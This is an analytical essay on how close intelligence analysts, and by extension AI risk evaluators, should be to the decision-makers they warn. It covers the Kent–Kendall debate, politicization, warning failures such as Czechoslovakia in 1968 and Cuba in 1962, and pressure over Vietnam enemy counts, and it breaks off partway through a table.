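# How close should those who warn be to those who decide? Intelligence analysts, policymakers and AI risk evaluators

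## What does a warning producer do, and why does distance from the decision-maker matter?

A warning producer is a person or body whose job is to tell a decision-maker about a danger in time to act. The decision-maker is whoever has the authority to act, such as a president, minister, general or chief executive. Most of the writing on this relationship comes from intelligence, where governments employ analysts to watch other states and armed groups and report signs of danger. An analyst who works close to a minister learns what the minister is trying to decide and can get a hearing at short notice, but also learns which conclusions the minister would rather not read. People have disagreed about how to handle this since at least 1949, when the American scholars Sherman Kent and Willmoore Kendall debated it in print.

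Warnings about AI risks come from AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models and advise the state), from third-party evaluators outside both the state and the company whose model they test, and from safety teams inside the companies. They all share the analyst's difficulty, because someone else decides whether to release, restrict or stop a model.

### From raw information to a reader

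Intelligence starts as fragments, such as an intercepted message, a photograph, an agent's report, or news that a country has called up its reservists. Collectors in the field choose what to forward. An analyst checks where each item came from, compares it with what arrived weeks or months earlier, and writes up what it probably means. Supervisors edit the draft, other agencies comment or object, and the result goes out as a written assessment or a spoken briefing. Warning analysts also distinguish indicators from indications. An indicator is a step an adversary would probably take before attacking, such as moving ammunition forward, and an indication is evidence that the adversary is taking it.

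People make choices at each of these stages, and information gets lost. In the summer of 1968, while Soviet and allied forces gathered around Czechoslovakia, US agencies had so much material that some of the most telling items apparently never reached senior intelligence officials, let alone the White House. Coordination between agencies can also weaken a warning, because the wording they can all accept, such as "activity remains high and the situation is tense", is often too mild to alarm anyone.

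In *Toward a More Constructive Conversation between Policymakers and Intelligence Analysts*, Mohr (2023) writes that policymakers work late, rarely have time to read, and may regard intelligence as "optional equipment". Mohr had spent nineteen years in US intelligence and had also served on the National Security Council staff, the president's foreign-policy office. Davis (2003), in *Analytic Professionalism and the Policymaking Process*, an essay from the CIA's centre for the study of analysis, accepts that officials may turn to academics, businesses or their own staff whenever they like, and describes the result as a buyer's market. So an agency that sends out an assessment shouldn't assume that anyone has read it.

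### Strategic warning and notice of an attack

Strategic warning is notice that a serious threat is developing, given early enough to change policy or preparations. Tactical warning concerns when and where a particular attack will happen, and who will carry it out. Davis's *Strategic Warning* distinguishes them by purpose. Tactical warning is meant to prevent or limit a specific incident, while strategic warning informs decisions about security in general. Small Wars Journal points out that, by the CIA's definition, Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 2001 were tactical surprises despite their scale. Washington had long known about Japan's ambitions in the Pacific.

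Cynthia Grabo, a US warning analyst who trained others in the work, argued that evidence of an attack often becomes scarcer just before it happens. She made the argument in *Strategic Warning*, an older article that shares its main title with Davis's paper. Outsiders can most easily see the big preparations, the movement of divisions and supplies, but armies make those weeks or months in advance. The last few days are left for staff meetings, the issue of ammunition and a final order, which are mostly hidden. American doctrine was once based on the opposite assumption, that warning improves as an attack gets nearer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined strategic warning as notice that hostilities "may be imminent", and a national estimate of 1966 held that intelligence would probably detect a Soviet intent to attack only a few hours ahead, if at all.

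Timing is also the easiest part of a plan to change. In a count Grabo cites of 162 operations with a set date, about 44 per cent started late, 5 per cent early, and only 51 per cent on schedule. In 1945 Japanese intelligence had strategic warning of a Soviet attack but no tactical warning. It watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for seven months and judged correctly that they would attack and that they would be ready at any time after 1 August, but it had no immediate notice when the attack came on the night of 8 August.

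The Czechoslovak case went worse. The invasion force was largely in place by 1 August 1968, when US intelligence reached its firmest judgments about Soviet readiness. Analysts relaxed after Moscow and Prague reached a shaky political agreement, and their assessments emphasized the threat less, although the force was still growing. It crossed the border on the night of 20 August. On Grabo's reading, the agencies had clearly reported that the Soviet Union could invade but put off saying whether it would, apparently in the hope of better evidence, which experience gave them little reason to expect.

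In *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) proposes dropping the terms "strategic" and "tactical" because a literature review and consultations with practitioners showed that people use them in contradictory ways. Proctor replaces them with four functions: exploring the range of threats, tracking particular ones, supporting decisions during a fast-moving crisis, and delivering explicit warnings to the people with authority to act. Proctor also wants warning to focus more on possibilities than probabilities, whereas Grabo defines strategic warning as a forecast of probable attack. The complaint about vocabulary is fair (Grabo also disputed an official definition), but the new functions keep the old distinction, since exploration informs strategy and budgets while crisis support informs the movement of forces.

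The distinction also affects how close a warner should be to the decision-maker. A radar operator who sees bombers approaching needs a working telephone, but an analyst who thinks a neighbour will probably go to war some time this year needs a decision-maker who is willing to listen, because the analyst is asking for expensive changes on incomplete evidence.

### When a warning counts as given

*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) quotes Grabo's line that "warning that exists only in the mind of the analyst is useless." Grabo's standard was stricter than the quotation suggests, because it also required the decision-maker to receive the warning and recognize it as one. An ominous phrase on the sixth page of a long factual survey fails this test, even if the agency later cites it to show that it was right. Saying that an adversary "could attack if it chose to" also fails, because it seems to imply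 that the adversary has not yet chosen to attack, which a hurried reader may take as good news.

Proctor's principles also describe a warning as an explicit communication that tries to persuade and that depends on the relationship between intelligence and policy. Distance matters because a warning producer's job is finished only when the decision-maker understands the warning, not when the document is correct. The producer therefore needs access to the decision-maker, a reputation for being worth hearing, and some idea of what the decision-maker is about to decide. The decision-maker can take that access away.

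### Politicization, irrelevance and plain error

Politicization means changing an assessment, or how it is presented, to fit a policy or preference instead of the evidence. It can be crude, as when an officer at a US military command told Mohr that they needed to "sing from the same sheet of music", meaning that the analysis should suit the command's objectives. In soft politicization, analysts tone down or withhold unwelcome judgments without being asked, to keep their access.

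Much of the pressure that policymakers put on analysts is legitimate, so pressure alone does not prove politicization. In 2003, amid the public dispute over intelligence on Iraq, Davis considered nine things a policymaker might do and judged six acceptable. Policymakers may reach their own conclusions, send an assessment back for another look, challenge the analysts' level of confidence, ask for the best case against the analysts' view, change the question from whether something will happen to how it might, and consult outsiders. They may not force analysts to alter a judgment, attribute to them more or less confidence than they hold, or attack their competence in the media to escape defending a policy. But as Davis conceded, a string of permissible requests for revision can push a conclusion closer to policy than the evidence allows, and it is then hard to say which request was improper.

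The opposite problem is irrelevance, when nobody reads the work, it comes too late, or it plays no part in the decision. A decision-maker who reads a warning, weighs it and rejects it has still used it. Ikani similarly counts a warning as politically successful if officials take it seriously, even if they then dismiss it on its substance.

Getting the answer wrong is a different problem from either of these. In October 1950 the US warning committee said it was increasingly likely that China had decided against open intervention in Korea. Within about a week, UN troops were in contact with Chinese troops. The analysts had reasoned that China would have intervened earlier, while its ally still had territory to save. This was sensible but wrong, and moving the analysts closer to the president or further away would not obviously have corrected it.

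Ikani offers a way to distinguish such cases by asking separately whether analysts understood the threat, whether the warning reached the right people, and whether those people were receptive. Plain error is a failure of understanding, while irrelevance is a failure of reach or receptiveness. Politicization is harder to place because its cause is political but the damage appears in the analysis. Someone who has only the finished text may be unable to tell a politicized judgment from an honest mistake.

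Some cases are hard to classify even when the motives are known. In October 1969 American analysts saw North Vietnamese troops moving towards the Plain of Jars in northern Laos and began to forecast a major offensive in their weekly report. After eight weeks they dropped the forecast. Grabo recalls that nobody thought it was wrong, but readers had started to ask where the offensive was, and the warning was losing its effect. The analysts renewed it in January, and the attack came in mid-February. No policy was at stake and no one had pressured them. Still, they had changed the report because of how readers were reacting, even though their own judgment was the same, and they had a respectable motive, which was to make sure readers would believe the next warning.

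One failure can also lead to the other, because a reputation for politicization can make an accurate warning easier to dismiss. The United States repeatedly warned its allies before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but Paris and Berlin were not convinced. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave overland. Ikani attributes much of the allies' doubt to the memory of Iraq two decades earlier, and cites a French insider's remark that American intelligence "was considered to be prone to political manipulation".

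### Findings, judgments and recommendations

A warning producer can stop at a finding (what somebody observed), go on to a judgment (what the observation implies about the risk), or go further and make a recommendation (what the decision-maker should do). For Czechoslovakia in August 1968, the finding was that an invasion force stood ready and was still growing. "The Soviet Union will probably invade" would have been a judgment. "Put NATO on alert" would have been a recommendation, and may well have been a bad one. In AI testing, an evaluator might find that a model completed seven of ten simulated break-ins to a computer network. The judgment could be that the model would let an unskilled criminal attack a small company, and the recommendation could be to delay release until the developer has added safeguards.

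Each level requires something the level below does not contain. The seven break-ins are weak evidence about real criminals until someone argues that the simulation resembles a real network. To turn a judgment into a recommendation, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and what is worth giving up to reduce it. Davis used this to explain why officials may properly act against an analyst's forecast, because a development the analyst rates as remote may still be dangerous enough to guard against. On this view, analysis informs policy but cannot replace it.

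Reporting evidence without making a judgment has drawbacks, as the unmade judgment of 1968 suggests, but making a judgment without supporting evidence is no better. In September 1962, US analysts estimated that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic missiles in Cuba. If they had predicted the opposite, President Kennedy would have had a correct judgment but no proof to show anyone, and could hardly have confronted Moscow before the photographs arrived in October.

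Intelligence services take the most care to keep warning separate from recommendation. Mohr notes that analysts decline some questions because those questions stray into policy. But analysts can easily slip into recommendation by accident. When an official asks which openings might help a policy along, the analyst's list can begin to read like advocacy. Davis's remedy was to set out the costs and risks of each opening beside its benefits.

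### Why success is hard to score

Suppose an analyst warns of an attack, the government mobilises, and no attack comes. Perhaps the mobilisation deterred it, or perhaps nobody ever meant to attack. The two cases look alike from outside, and the government has paid for the mobilisation in both. Ikani repeats an older observation that most successful warnings appear to be false alarms. Ignored warnings are much easier to test, because if they were right, the disaster happens.

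The evidence on warning is skewed because successes are less visible and often stay classified, and scholars have mostly written about individual famous failures. A rule based on those failures about how close analysts should be to decision-makers would leave out most of the cases in which the arrangement worked.

Postponed attacks distort the record further. Colonel Hans Oster, deputy chief of German counterintelligence, told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin about nearly every date that Hitler set for the attack in the west. Hitler reportedly put it off 29 times. When Oster gave a week's notice of the real date in May 1940, the Dutch had received so many warnings from him that they did not even alert their forces. By Grabo's account, the earlier warnings had been true when he gave them, but the postponements made him less credible.

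Decision-makers also weigh false alarms and ignored warnings unequally. According to The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, an official who acts on a warning that comes to nothing suffers visible, personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a sound warning spreads across predecessors, colleagues and institutions.

Even when the event does happen, experts can disagree about whether anyone gave warning. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites work by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett that lists the Korean War among the cases in which leaders failed to heed an unambiguous warning from US intelligence. Grabo writes that the North Korean attack of June 1950 was a surprise at every level and that official intelligence publications had not predicted it. They may be referring to different moments of the war. But if specialists can disagree about whether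 there was warning of the same war, a simple tally of hits and misses is not very useful.

Ikani proposes to grade the steps instead, on a scale from full success to complete failure. Full success requires that decision-makers receive the warning in time, are open to it, understand what it predicts, and accept that they have to consider a response. By that measure, the American warning about Ukraine succeeded inside the US government, although the invasion went ahead. Grading the steps is an improvement for events that happen, but it helps less when officials heed a warning and nothing follows, because a grade for accuracy still depends on what the adversary would otherwise have done. Archives opened decades later sometimes settle that question. A company that holds back a model after a safety warning has no such archive, but its testers can at least run the model again.

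## What are the arguments for distance and for closeness?

Two Yale professors set the terms of this argument in 1949. Sherman Kent, a historian, argued in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* for keeping analysts in an organisation separate from the officials they served. Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist, attacked the book the same year in the journal *World Politics*. Kent had thanked Kendall in his preface for reading the manuscript, but according to Davis, in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Kent apparently never thought the review worth answering.

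Everyone who has joined the debate since has relied on some belief about how leaders make decisions, often without defending it. History provides at least a rough test of each.

### Kent's case for separation

Kent wrote after losing a bureaucratic fight and having a bad experience of closeness to policymakers. During the Second World War he worked in the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime forerunner. In 1945 the branch's 1,500 staff moved to the State Department, which soon scattered them among its regional bureaus, under the officials who ran policy there. The government's budget office had recommended this kind of arrangement, on the principle that intelligence belongs where decisions are made. Kent resigned in 1946. *Synthesizing with Clients*, a later article published by the CIA, suggests that the plan never really took effect, perhaps partly because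 an advisory board Kent chaired had undercut it.

In Kent's book, intelligence supplies expert knowledge of other countries, and officials who understand American politics use it to make policy. Analysts stand behind the decision-maker "with the book open at the right page" and point out facts he may be neglecting. If he asks, they compare courses of action, but they don't choose one. Kent thought that when analysts work directly for policy officials, their bosses can turn them into extra operational staff, occupy them with trivial questions, or let research standards slip. He thought good administration could solve most of these problems, but he saw no cure for analysts skewing their work towards what the boss hoped or feared. Gomez (2023) notes in *Intelligence and Policymaking* that Kent drew support from the journalist Walter Lippmann, who wanted the staff that investigates and the staff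 that executes to answer to different heads.

Kent also worried about isolation, which later analysts tended to forget. Analysts cannot serve a decision-maker whose mind they do not know, so they have to keep asking for guidance. He conceded that standing too far away was the greater danger. In his 1987 essay *The CIA and American Foreign Policy*, Gates recalls Kent's image of a medieval knight under so much armour that he was absolutely safe and completely useless. Kent's solution was to separate the two organisations and then try every known device to acquaint them with each other. This is consistent with his concession if isolation, though the greater danger, is the one that can be cured.

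Kent's argument assumes that decisions have a stage at which officials stop and look for knowledge. They had one under President Eisenhower. The National Security Council met on a regular schedule and its briefing books took account of national estimates, so officials had a reason to care what the estimates contained. Ray Cline, a senior CIA official, compared this to American football, where the team huddles before each play. Kennedy's White House was more like basketball, with everyone in constant motion, and analysts often arrived too late. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger disliked the CIA's analysis, and officials under them bypassed it even more often. Kent's assumption therefore fits only one style of government, and analysts cannot choose how a president governs.

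Even the 1950s are an awkward example for those who favour separation, because close personal ties helped the CIA get a hearing from policymakers. For much of the decade, the CIA director and the secretary of state were brothers, Allen and John Foster Dulles. For part of it, the CIA's head of analysis and the State Department's head of policy planning, who were old law-school classmates, drove to work together.

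### Kendall's reply

Kendall thought Kent had misunderstood what intelligence was for. He accused Kent, and official Washington with him, of a compulsive preoccupation with prediction, as if events were "a tape all printed up inside a machine" and the analyst's job was to read it out. Leaders want to change what happens. Kendall's review, *The Function of Intelligence* (1949), illustrates the alternative in a footnote. An "absolute" prediction states that General de Gaulle will come to power in six months. A "contingent" one lists the factors that will decide whether he does, and how outsiders could influence them. (Brown (2020), in *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?*, takes contingent prediction to mean forecasting anything with many interacting causes. Kendall's footnote is narrower, because it concerns causes that somebody can act on.)

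Kendall also complained that Kent's analysts could research only foreign countries, so their reports could never consider a US policy other than the current one. He thought they should write for elected leaders, whose picture of the world was what mattered, rather than for mid-level planners. He believed analysts would get guidance only by producing work worth guiding, not just by asking for it.

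A lot of later experience supports Kendall on that last point. In 1996 an American working group on intelligence reform concluded that analysis exists to help policymakers shape the future, not to predict it. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of CIA analysis, compared the analyst to a football scout, whose job is to help the coach plan by studying the other team's weaknesses, not to forecast the score. Kendall's form also suits warning, because "they will probably attack unless we do this" gives the reader something to do.

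The weakness of Kendall's model is that the analyst takes the leader's goal as given. Someone whose job is to find ways to achieve a goal will have trouble reporting that none will work. Gates recalls that during the Vietnam war, CIA analysis implying that the policy was inadequate constantly caused friction. Kendall's kind of analyst would have faced strong pressure to list more opportunities instead. Davis observes that this analyst sounds much like a director on the National Security Council staff. Those directors already do this work in support of the president's policy.

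### Kent's second thoughts

Kent headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, and in his later years there he came to favour more distance. He warned a colleague that analysts who "go downtown" would start to serve power instead of truth. He imagined intelligence officers with three wishes: to know everything, to be believed, and so to influence policy for the good. He thought officers who wished for influence first would become one more policy voice, and an unwanted one, but that influence might follow by itself if they concentrated on knowledge and credibility.

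That idea got a fair test in the 1960s and 1970s, and it did badly. According to Davis, CIA analysts in those decades generally expected quality and integrity to win them attention, but policymakers increasingly did without the analysts.

After retiring, Kent came to hold that warning fails because analysts and policymakers are too far apart, and that judgments about an adversary's intentions fail because the two are too close. This view comes from his training lectures of 1971 to 1973, which Davis reconstructs from pencilled notes in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*.

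Kent argued that analysts overwarn because they dread missing something important. Policymakers know this, and they also know that acting on a warning about even a minor crisis means meetings, cables and contingency plans for perhaps a hundred officials. Only an overstated warning would get their attention, and Kent rejected overstatement: "It ain't honest. It ain't prudent." He could only ask analysts to show restraint, policymakers to keep an open mind and, above all, both to talk more with each other. Davis goes further and would have policymakers help choose which dangers to watch and which signs should count as alarming, so that they have a stake in the warnings.

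In estimates of intentions, Kent feared intellectual closeness between analysts and policymakers. An estimate is first given with odds, but its readers later forget them. The worst case is when the estimate matches what policymakers already believe, because then neither they nor the analysts have a reason to reopen it. His best example was the mistaken September 1962 estimate about missiles in Cuba.

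Brown uses the same failure to argue for closeness. On his reading, Kent's analysts were so independent of policymaking that they did not know how provocative the American missiles in Turkey were, and so could not see why Khrushchev might gamble. But Kent asked four of the president's most important advisers on the Soviet Union, all serving or former ambassadors, what they had thought at the time. All four said they had believed the estimate, though they were much closer to policy than his staff. The CIA's director, John McCone, did expect the missiles, and Gates writes that he told Kennedy so. Kent thought McCone could not have persuaded the other advisers even with the president's ear, because he had an intuition and no argument. On this evidence, moving the analysts closer to policymakers would not have corrected the estimate. That required a reasoned case for the unlikely answer, which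 an analyst can build at any distance.

### Gates and the case for engagement

Robert Gates ran the CIA's analysis directorate from 1982 to 1986 and later became the agency's director. He had returned from the National Security Council staff complaining that CIA analysts knew how every government in the world worked except their own. He wanted each assessment to spell out what it implied for US policy, and ideally to highlight an opportunity or threat its readers faced. He believed analysts had to be "down in the trenches with the policymakers" to be relevant or timely. Davis was teaching a course for experienced analysts at the time, and his students regularly cited Kent against Gates's approach, although Kent himself had demanded guidance from policymakers.

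Gates's view of policymakers is less flattering than Kent's. In the 1987 essay, he writes that they think in the short term (he had heard that an assistant secretary lasts 21 months on average), like intelligence that supports what they already want to do, and usually ignore the rest. In 21 years, he had never heard anyone call a CIA assessment biased when they agreed with it.

Gates thought distance could also distort analysis. When Secretary of State Alexander Haig asserted that the Soviet Union was behind international terrorism, analysts set out to prove him wrong, and their early drafts left out extensive and well-documented indirect Soviet support for terrorist groups. Gates wrote that intelligence officers sometimes feel a strong impulse to show that a policy is misguided.

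In his account, analysts who work closely with policymakers stay honest partly because of their own integrity and partly because many people read their work. In 1986 the CIA sent Congress some 5,000 reports. Members of both parties saw them, so an analyst who slanted a paper to please the administration would be giving its opponents evidence of the bias. This safeguard depends on divided power, so it is absent when a warning producer reports privately to one leader.

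At Gates's confirmation hearings in 1991, former analysts accused him of forcing reports into a hard anti-Soviet line. The Nation's *The Evil Abstraction* found two of them credible when they testified that he had blocked dissenting reports and promoted a shoddy paper tying Moscow to the 1981 attempt on the Pope's life. The hearings did not settle the dispute. But if the charges were even partly right, congressional scrutiny is an incomplete safeguard, because Congress cannot scrutinise a report that a manager has blocked before the agency issues it.

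*Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis 2002) summarises several American reviews from 1996 that nonetheless favoured engagement. The Brown Commission, chartered by Congress, judged that analysts were in greater danger of becoming irrelevant than of becoming politicized, and a Council on Foreign Relations task force reached much the same view. These verdicts were less independent than they look. The same two former officials sat on the Council's task force and on another of the panels, and the Brown Commission adopted a remark Davis had made as a witness, that an analyst in no danger of being politicized is probably not doing his job. The commission also reported that senior officials with a personal briefer were generally satisfied, which is evidence that they felt well served but little evidence of whether the briefings were right.

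### Betts, Lowenthal and the shape of the barrier

Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, agreed that leaders fail to use intelligence more often than they misuse it. In *Enemies of Intelligence*, reviewed in The American Interest (2007), he recommends politicizing intelligence in a harmless sense. He says analysts should answer the questions officials are actually asking and present the answers in a way that engages their concerns, without changing the judgment. The reviewer, who had managed national estimates, remembered too many papers that amounted to "whither Germany?", a question policymakers virtually never ask. Pherson and Pherson's textbook quotes Betts's "irrevocable norm" that policy preferences must never determine intelligence judgments.

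Betts's advice works if packaging and judgment can be cleanly separated. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons suggests that they may not be separable. Betts thought it was the proper estimate to make from the evidence then available. Its managers had kept out the usual weasel words, which is good packaging by the ordinary standards of writing for busy people, but the reviewer thought the estimate's real failing was that this prose made it sound far more certain than the evidence allowed.

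His position also relies on something other than distance to protect the judgment. In 2007 he opposed a fixed term for the director of national intelligence because he thought rapport with the president mattered more. *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* (Betts, 2025) is much more pessimistic. In it he writes that analysts' insulation from policymakers held for decades, with manageable exceptions, then broke down quickly, and that the CIA's autonomy "seems to have disappeared". He now lists term appointments among the possible remedies.

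Mark Lowenthal, a former senior intelligence official, described the barrier as a semi-permeable membrane in his textbook *Intelligence: From Secrets to Policy*. Policymakers may cross it to offer their own assessments, but analysts may not cross it to recommend policy. The premise is that whoever answers for the decision is entitled to be the final analyst, and officials do behave as if they believed it. Davis's *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* explains part of the reason. Analysts take "unlikely" to mean odds of roughly three to one against, and move on to the next question. Officials with a policy to advance see a one-in-four chance that may be worth pursuing, and know that the president will blame them if it goes wrong.

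Lowenthal's membrane keeps analysts from turning into advocates. It does less to prevent the skewing that Kent thought incurable, because that pressure comes from policymakers, whom Lowenthal allows to cross the membrane. It needs a second rule, such as one Gates quotes from William Webster, the CIA's director in 1987, that policymakers may ignore an assessment or tear it up but may not change it.

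### Does closeness really distort?

*At Arm's Length or At the Elbow?*, a 2007 article by Stephen Marrin, a former CIA analyst turned academic, treats the distance between analysts and decision-makers as something that needs explaining. The usual assumption is that analysts gain influence but lose objectivity as they move closer to decision-makers. Gomez cites Marrin's later case studies as evidence that analysts can work close to policymakers without distorting their analysis, and that separation alone does not remove bias. These are modest claims, because closeness could still make distortion more likely on average even if some close analysts stay honest.

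British analysts and policymakers work much more closely together than their American counterparts, and one of the 1996 panels held Britain up as a model. Lamanna (2011), a doctoral dissertation on the two countries, suggests that people have more to gain by politicizing intelligence in the United States, because its government is larger, less secretive and less centralised, and that the greater distance there developed to limit their opportunities. If that is right, the United States could adopt Britain's closer working relationship and get worse results than Britain does.

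Gomez proposes to embed analysts in policy offices at every level, with colleagues at the home agency sending them analysis. He trusts that the ethic of objectivity American intelligence has built up over 75 years would survive the move, but he also credits separation with establishing that ethic. No one knows whether it would last a generation without separation. Brown compares analysts to doctors and lawyers, who work closely with clients and still give them bad news. But a doctor who loses one patient has others, whereas analysts, as Davis remarks, have no other market for their work.

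### An illustration with invented numbers

A small calculation helps to locate the disagreement. The figures are made up. Suppose an analyst can stand in one of three positions, and that moving closer makes leaders more likely to heed an assessment but also makes distortion more likely. An assessment that nobody heeds is worth nothing. A sound one that a leader heeds gains 1, and a distorted one that a leader heeds costs *c*. Then

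net value = share heeded × (share undistorted − *c* × share distorted).

With *c* = 1, the middle position gives 0.60 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.42. The table repeats the sum for other costs.

| Position | Heeded | Undistorted | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.25 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 30% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Middle | 60% | 85% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Close | 90% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0 | −0.90 |

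The best position depends on *c*, the harm a distorted assessment does relative to the good a sound one does. When the two are equal (*c* = 1), the close position has no net value and the distant one does better. The close position does better than the distant one only when *c* is below about 0.38. It never does better than the middle position, even when distortion does no harm, because the middle position produces more assessments that are both sound and heeded (51 per cent against 45). The distant position is best when *c* is above 3.

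A slanted assessment does serious harm when it persuades a leader to do something irreversible, but little harm when the leader would have done the same thing anyway or can easily reverse it. The best distance may therefore vary with the decision.

Most of the writers above dispute the figures in the other columns. Gates and Gomez would say that 50 per cent is too low for analysts with good training, review and outside readers. If those safeguards raised the figure to 74 per cent, the close position would beat the middle at *c* = 1. Kent, going by his three wishes, would say that 30 per cent understates the hearing credible analysts get. At 47 per cent, the distant position would win. The Haig episode suggests that 95 per cent is too high for distant analysts. The middle position wins partly because of the assumption that distortion grows slowly at first. If only 70 per cent of its assessments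 were sound, it would fall behind the distant position.

The formula also treats heeding and distortion as unrelated, which is probably wrong, since people who slant an assessment usually slant it towards what the leader wants to hear. If leaders heed every distorted assessment but the overall rates of heeding stay the same, the values at *c* = 1 fall to 0.20, 0.30 and −0.10. The positions rank in the same order, but the close one now does harm.

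## How does pressure change an assessment?

Working close to a minister changes an estimate only when somebody softens a sentence, drops a number or decides not to write the paper. Pillar, in *The Perils of Politicization*, compares an intelligence judgment to a sliding lever instead of a two-way switch, because most questions are about degree, such as how fast an adversary is arming. An official can therefore move a judgment slightly without forcing an analyst to change a "no" to a "yes", and may not know they have done it. Pillar worked at the CIA for 28 years and was the national intelligence officer for the Near East when the United States invaded Iraq.

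### Orders, hints and selection

In direct manipulation, a leader or an aide demands a particular finding, or puts compliant people in charge of producing it. In his doctoral dissertation in political science, *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, Rovner (2008) found few clear examples of outright demands. Such demands risk a scandal, and officials can always say they were only challenging sloppy work. Pillar adds that crude orders often fail because analysts resent them and know that any fair observer would side with the analysts.

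Choosing an agreeable intelligence chief is safer for a leader than asking for a different assessment. The leader may never need to ask, since the chief can promote agreeable people further down. Removals, including those since 2025, can also show analysts that agreeing helps their careers. *On the Politicization of Intelligence* (Tomes, 2015) repeats Betts's account of officials in 2002 and 2003 who tried to get rid of two experts whose assessments of Cuba and Syria did not match the administration's views. A leader can also set up a new office to write reports that the existing offices won't. Rovner suspects that this was the purpose of the Pentagon's Office of Special Plans, which looked for links between Iraq and terrorist groups before the war.

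Indirect manipulation works through hints about what the leader would like to read. An official may ask the same question repeatedly. Each request is proper by Davis's rules, but the answers accumulate. Pillar's example is the Bush administration's repeated requests for links between Iraq and al-Qaida. Analysts could search fairly every time and still produce a lopsided file, because nobody had asked them to search as hard for reasons to doubt the link. The official then concludes from the size of the file that there must be a link, forgetting that the file is large because of the repeated requests.

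Access and praise can also hint at which conclusions policymakers want. Analysts measure success partly by whether policymakers use and compliment their work, and Pillar observes that the compliments go mostly to papers that imply support for current policy. Analysts can tell which papers those are from the leader's speeches, without any private signal.

Managers who have to face the policymakers may also review drafts unevenly, asking harder questions about the unwelcome ones. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the evidence about a threat is balanced, half of all drafts say it is growing, and that is the conclusion the minister wants. If managers pass 90 per cent of the welcome drafts and 45 per cent of the unwelcome ones, two-thirds of the papers that reach the minister will say the threat is growing, even though no analyst has changed a word.

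Selective use happens after the analysts have finished, when officials quote the passages that help them and leave out the rest. Rovner treats this as neglect when an official only wants one supporting paper, and as politicization when the official means to teach analysts which papers are acceptable. Either way, the agency is in an awkward position because it has vouched for the individual facts but is not allowed to argue in public with its own government about what they show together.

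Analysts can also slant their work without pressure from above, and against the leader's wishes. Between 1965 and 1970, CIA economists wrongly insisted that North Vietnam was not shipping arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. *Politicization and Advantage* (Warner, 2019) cites a CIA history that found, through interviews with the participants, that some had not wanted to give the Pentagon or the White House an excuse to extend the war into Cambodia. President Nixon, who already distrusted the agency, concluded that its analysts had distorted the evidence, and in this case he was partly right.

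### Why a leader would bother

Leaders are free to ignore intelligence, but Rovner argues that they sometimes risk pressuring analysts to change it because they have an audience to persuade. In his oversell model, leaders have reason to do this when they have publicly committed to a policy that at least one "critical constituency" opposes or doubts. A critical constituency is any domestic group that can wreck the policy or the leader's career, such as voters, the legislature, the leader's own party or a determined single-issue lobby. If leaders also suspect that the intelligence agencies disagree, they have to worry that opponents will use that dissent. Pressing the agencies to change their view lets leaders keep the policy without appearing reckless for openly rejecting intelligence, while changing course would make them look weak.

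Intelligence is especially useful for persuading the public because critics cannot check secrets and analysts have a reputation for independence. An essay Rovner later wrote for the American think tank FPRI quotes a member of Tony Blair's communications staff on the draft of Britain's 2002 dossier about Iraqi weapons: "The more we advertise that unsupported assertions…come from intelligence, the better."

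The model predicts that pressure will follow the commitment and become cruder as the commitment hardens and the opposition grows. Rovner's simplest comparison is between two episodes under President Johnson. In 1964 the CIA's estimators rejected the domino theory, the idea that losing South Vietnam would bring down its neighbours one after another. This undercut the case for American intervention, but the White House ignored it. In 1967 the CIA challenged the official count of enemy forces, and the administration pressed it to back down. Between the two episodes, Johnson had committed himself to a long war and gained many opponents.

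The difference between 1964 and 1967 may have a simpler explanation, which is that closeness to the president led to the pressure. The CIA's director in 1964, John McCone, had a cold relationship with Johnson, whereas Richard Helms in 1967 had the president's respect and a regular seat at high-level discussions. Rovner accepts that both theories fit the overall result and says only that his better explains the timing and form of the pressure. The closeness theory has more trouble explaining 1969, when Nixon despised the CIA and kept it at a distance, yet his administration still pressed it to exaggerate the threat from a Soviet missile. If Rovner is right, keeping analysts at a distance will not protect them from a leader who badly needs their support.

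Rovner also says what would count against the model. One kind of evidence would be leaders often pressuring analysts over obscure or popular policies, where no opponent could hurt them, or doing so without having made any public commitment. Another would be crude pressure proving as common in quiet disputes as in bitter ones. But Rovner counts pressure that comes before the commitment as only partial disproof, since a leader may be preparing to make one, and a defender of the model could use this to explain away quite a few cases in which the pressure came first.

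The choice of cases is a bigger weakness. Rovner studied six, and in five of them leaders politicized intelligence. In the sixth, Vietnam in 1964, commitment and opposition were both missing. Such cases can show that these two conditions usually accompany pressure, but not how often a committed leader with angry opponents doesn't pressure analysts.

Some of Pillar's examples do not fit Rovner's model. In August 1964 analysts at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had to judge from unclear evidence whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin a second time. The administration plainly wanted them to conclude that the attack had happened. They did, and later research suggests they were wrong. Yet by Rovner's account, Johnson faced no serious domestic opposition over Vietnam at the time. Rovner's theory probably explains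 when leaders put pressure on analysts, while Pillar's explains why analysts favor the answer leaders want even without that pressure.

### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

The 1967 dispute is the best-documented American example of direct pressure, partly because it led to a libel trial in the 1980s that made many internal papers public. The dispute was over the order of battle, the official count of enemy forces, which the US military command in Saigon kept. Its commander, General William Westmoreland, was fighting a war of attrition, in which success meant killing or capturing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. His staff had predicted that the point at which this would happen, the "crossover", was close. CIA analysts thought the command was badly undercounting the irregulars, meaning guerrillas and part-time village militia. Harold Ford's history, published by the CIA,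 gives these figures.

| Date | Source of the figure | Enemy strength in South Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
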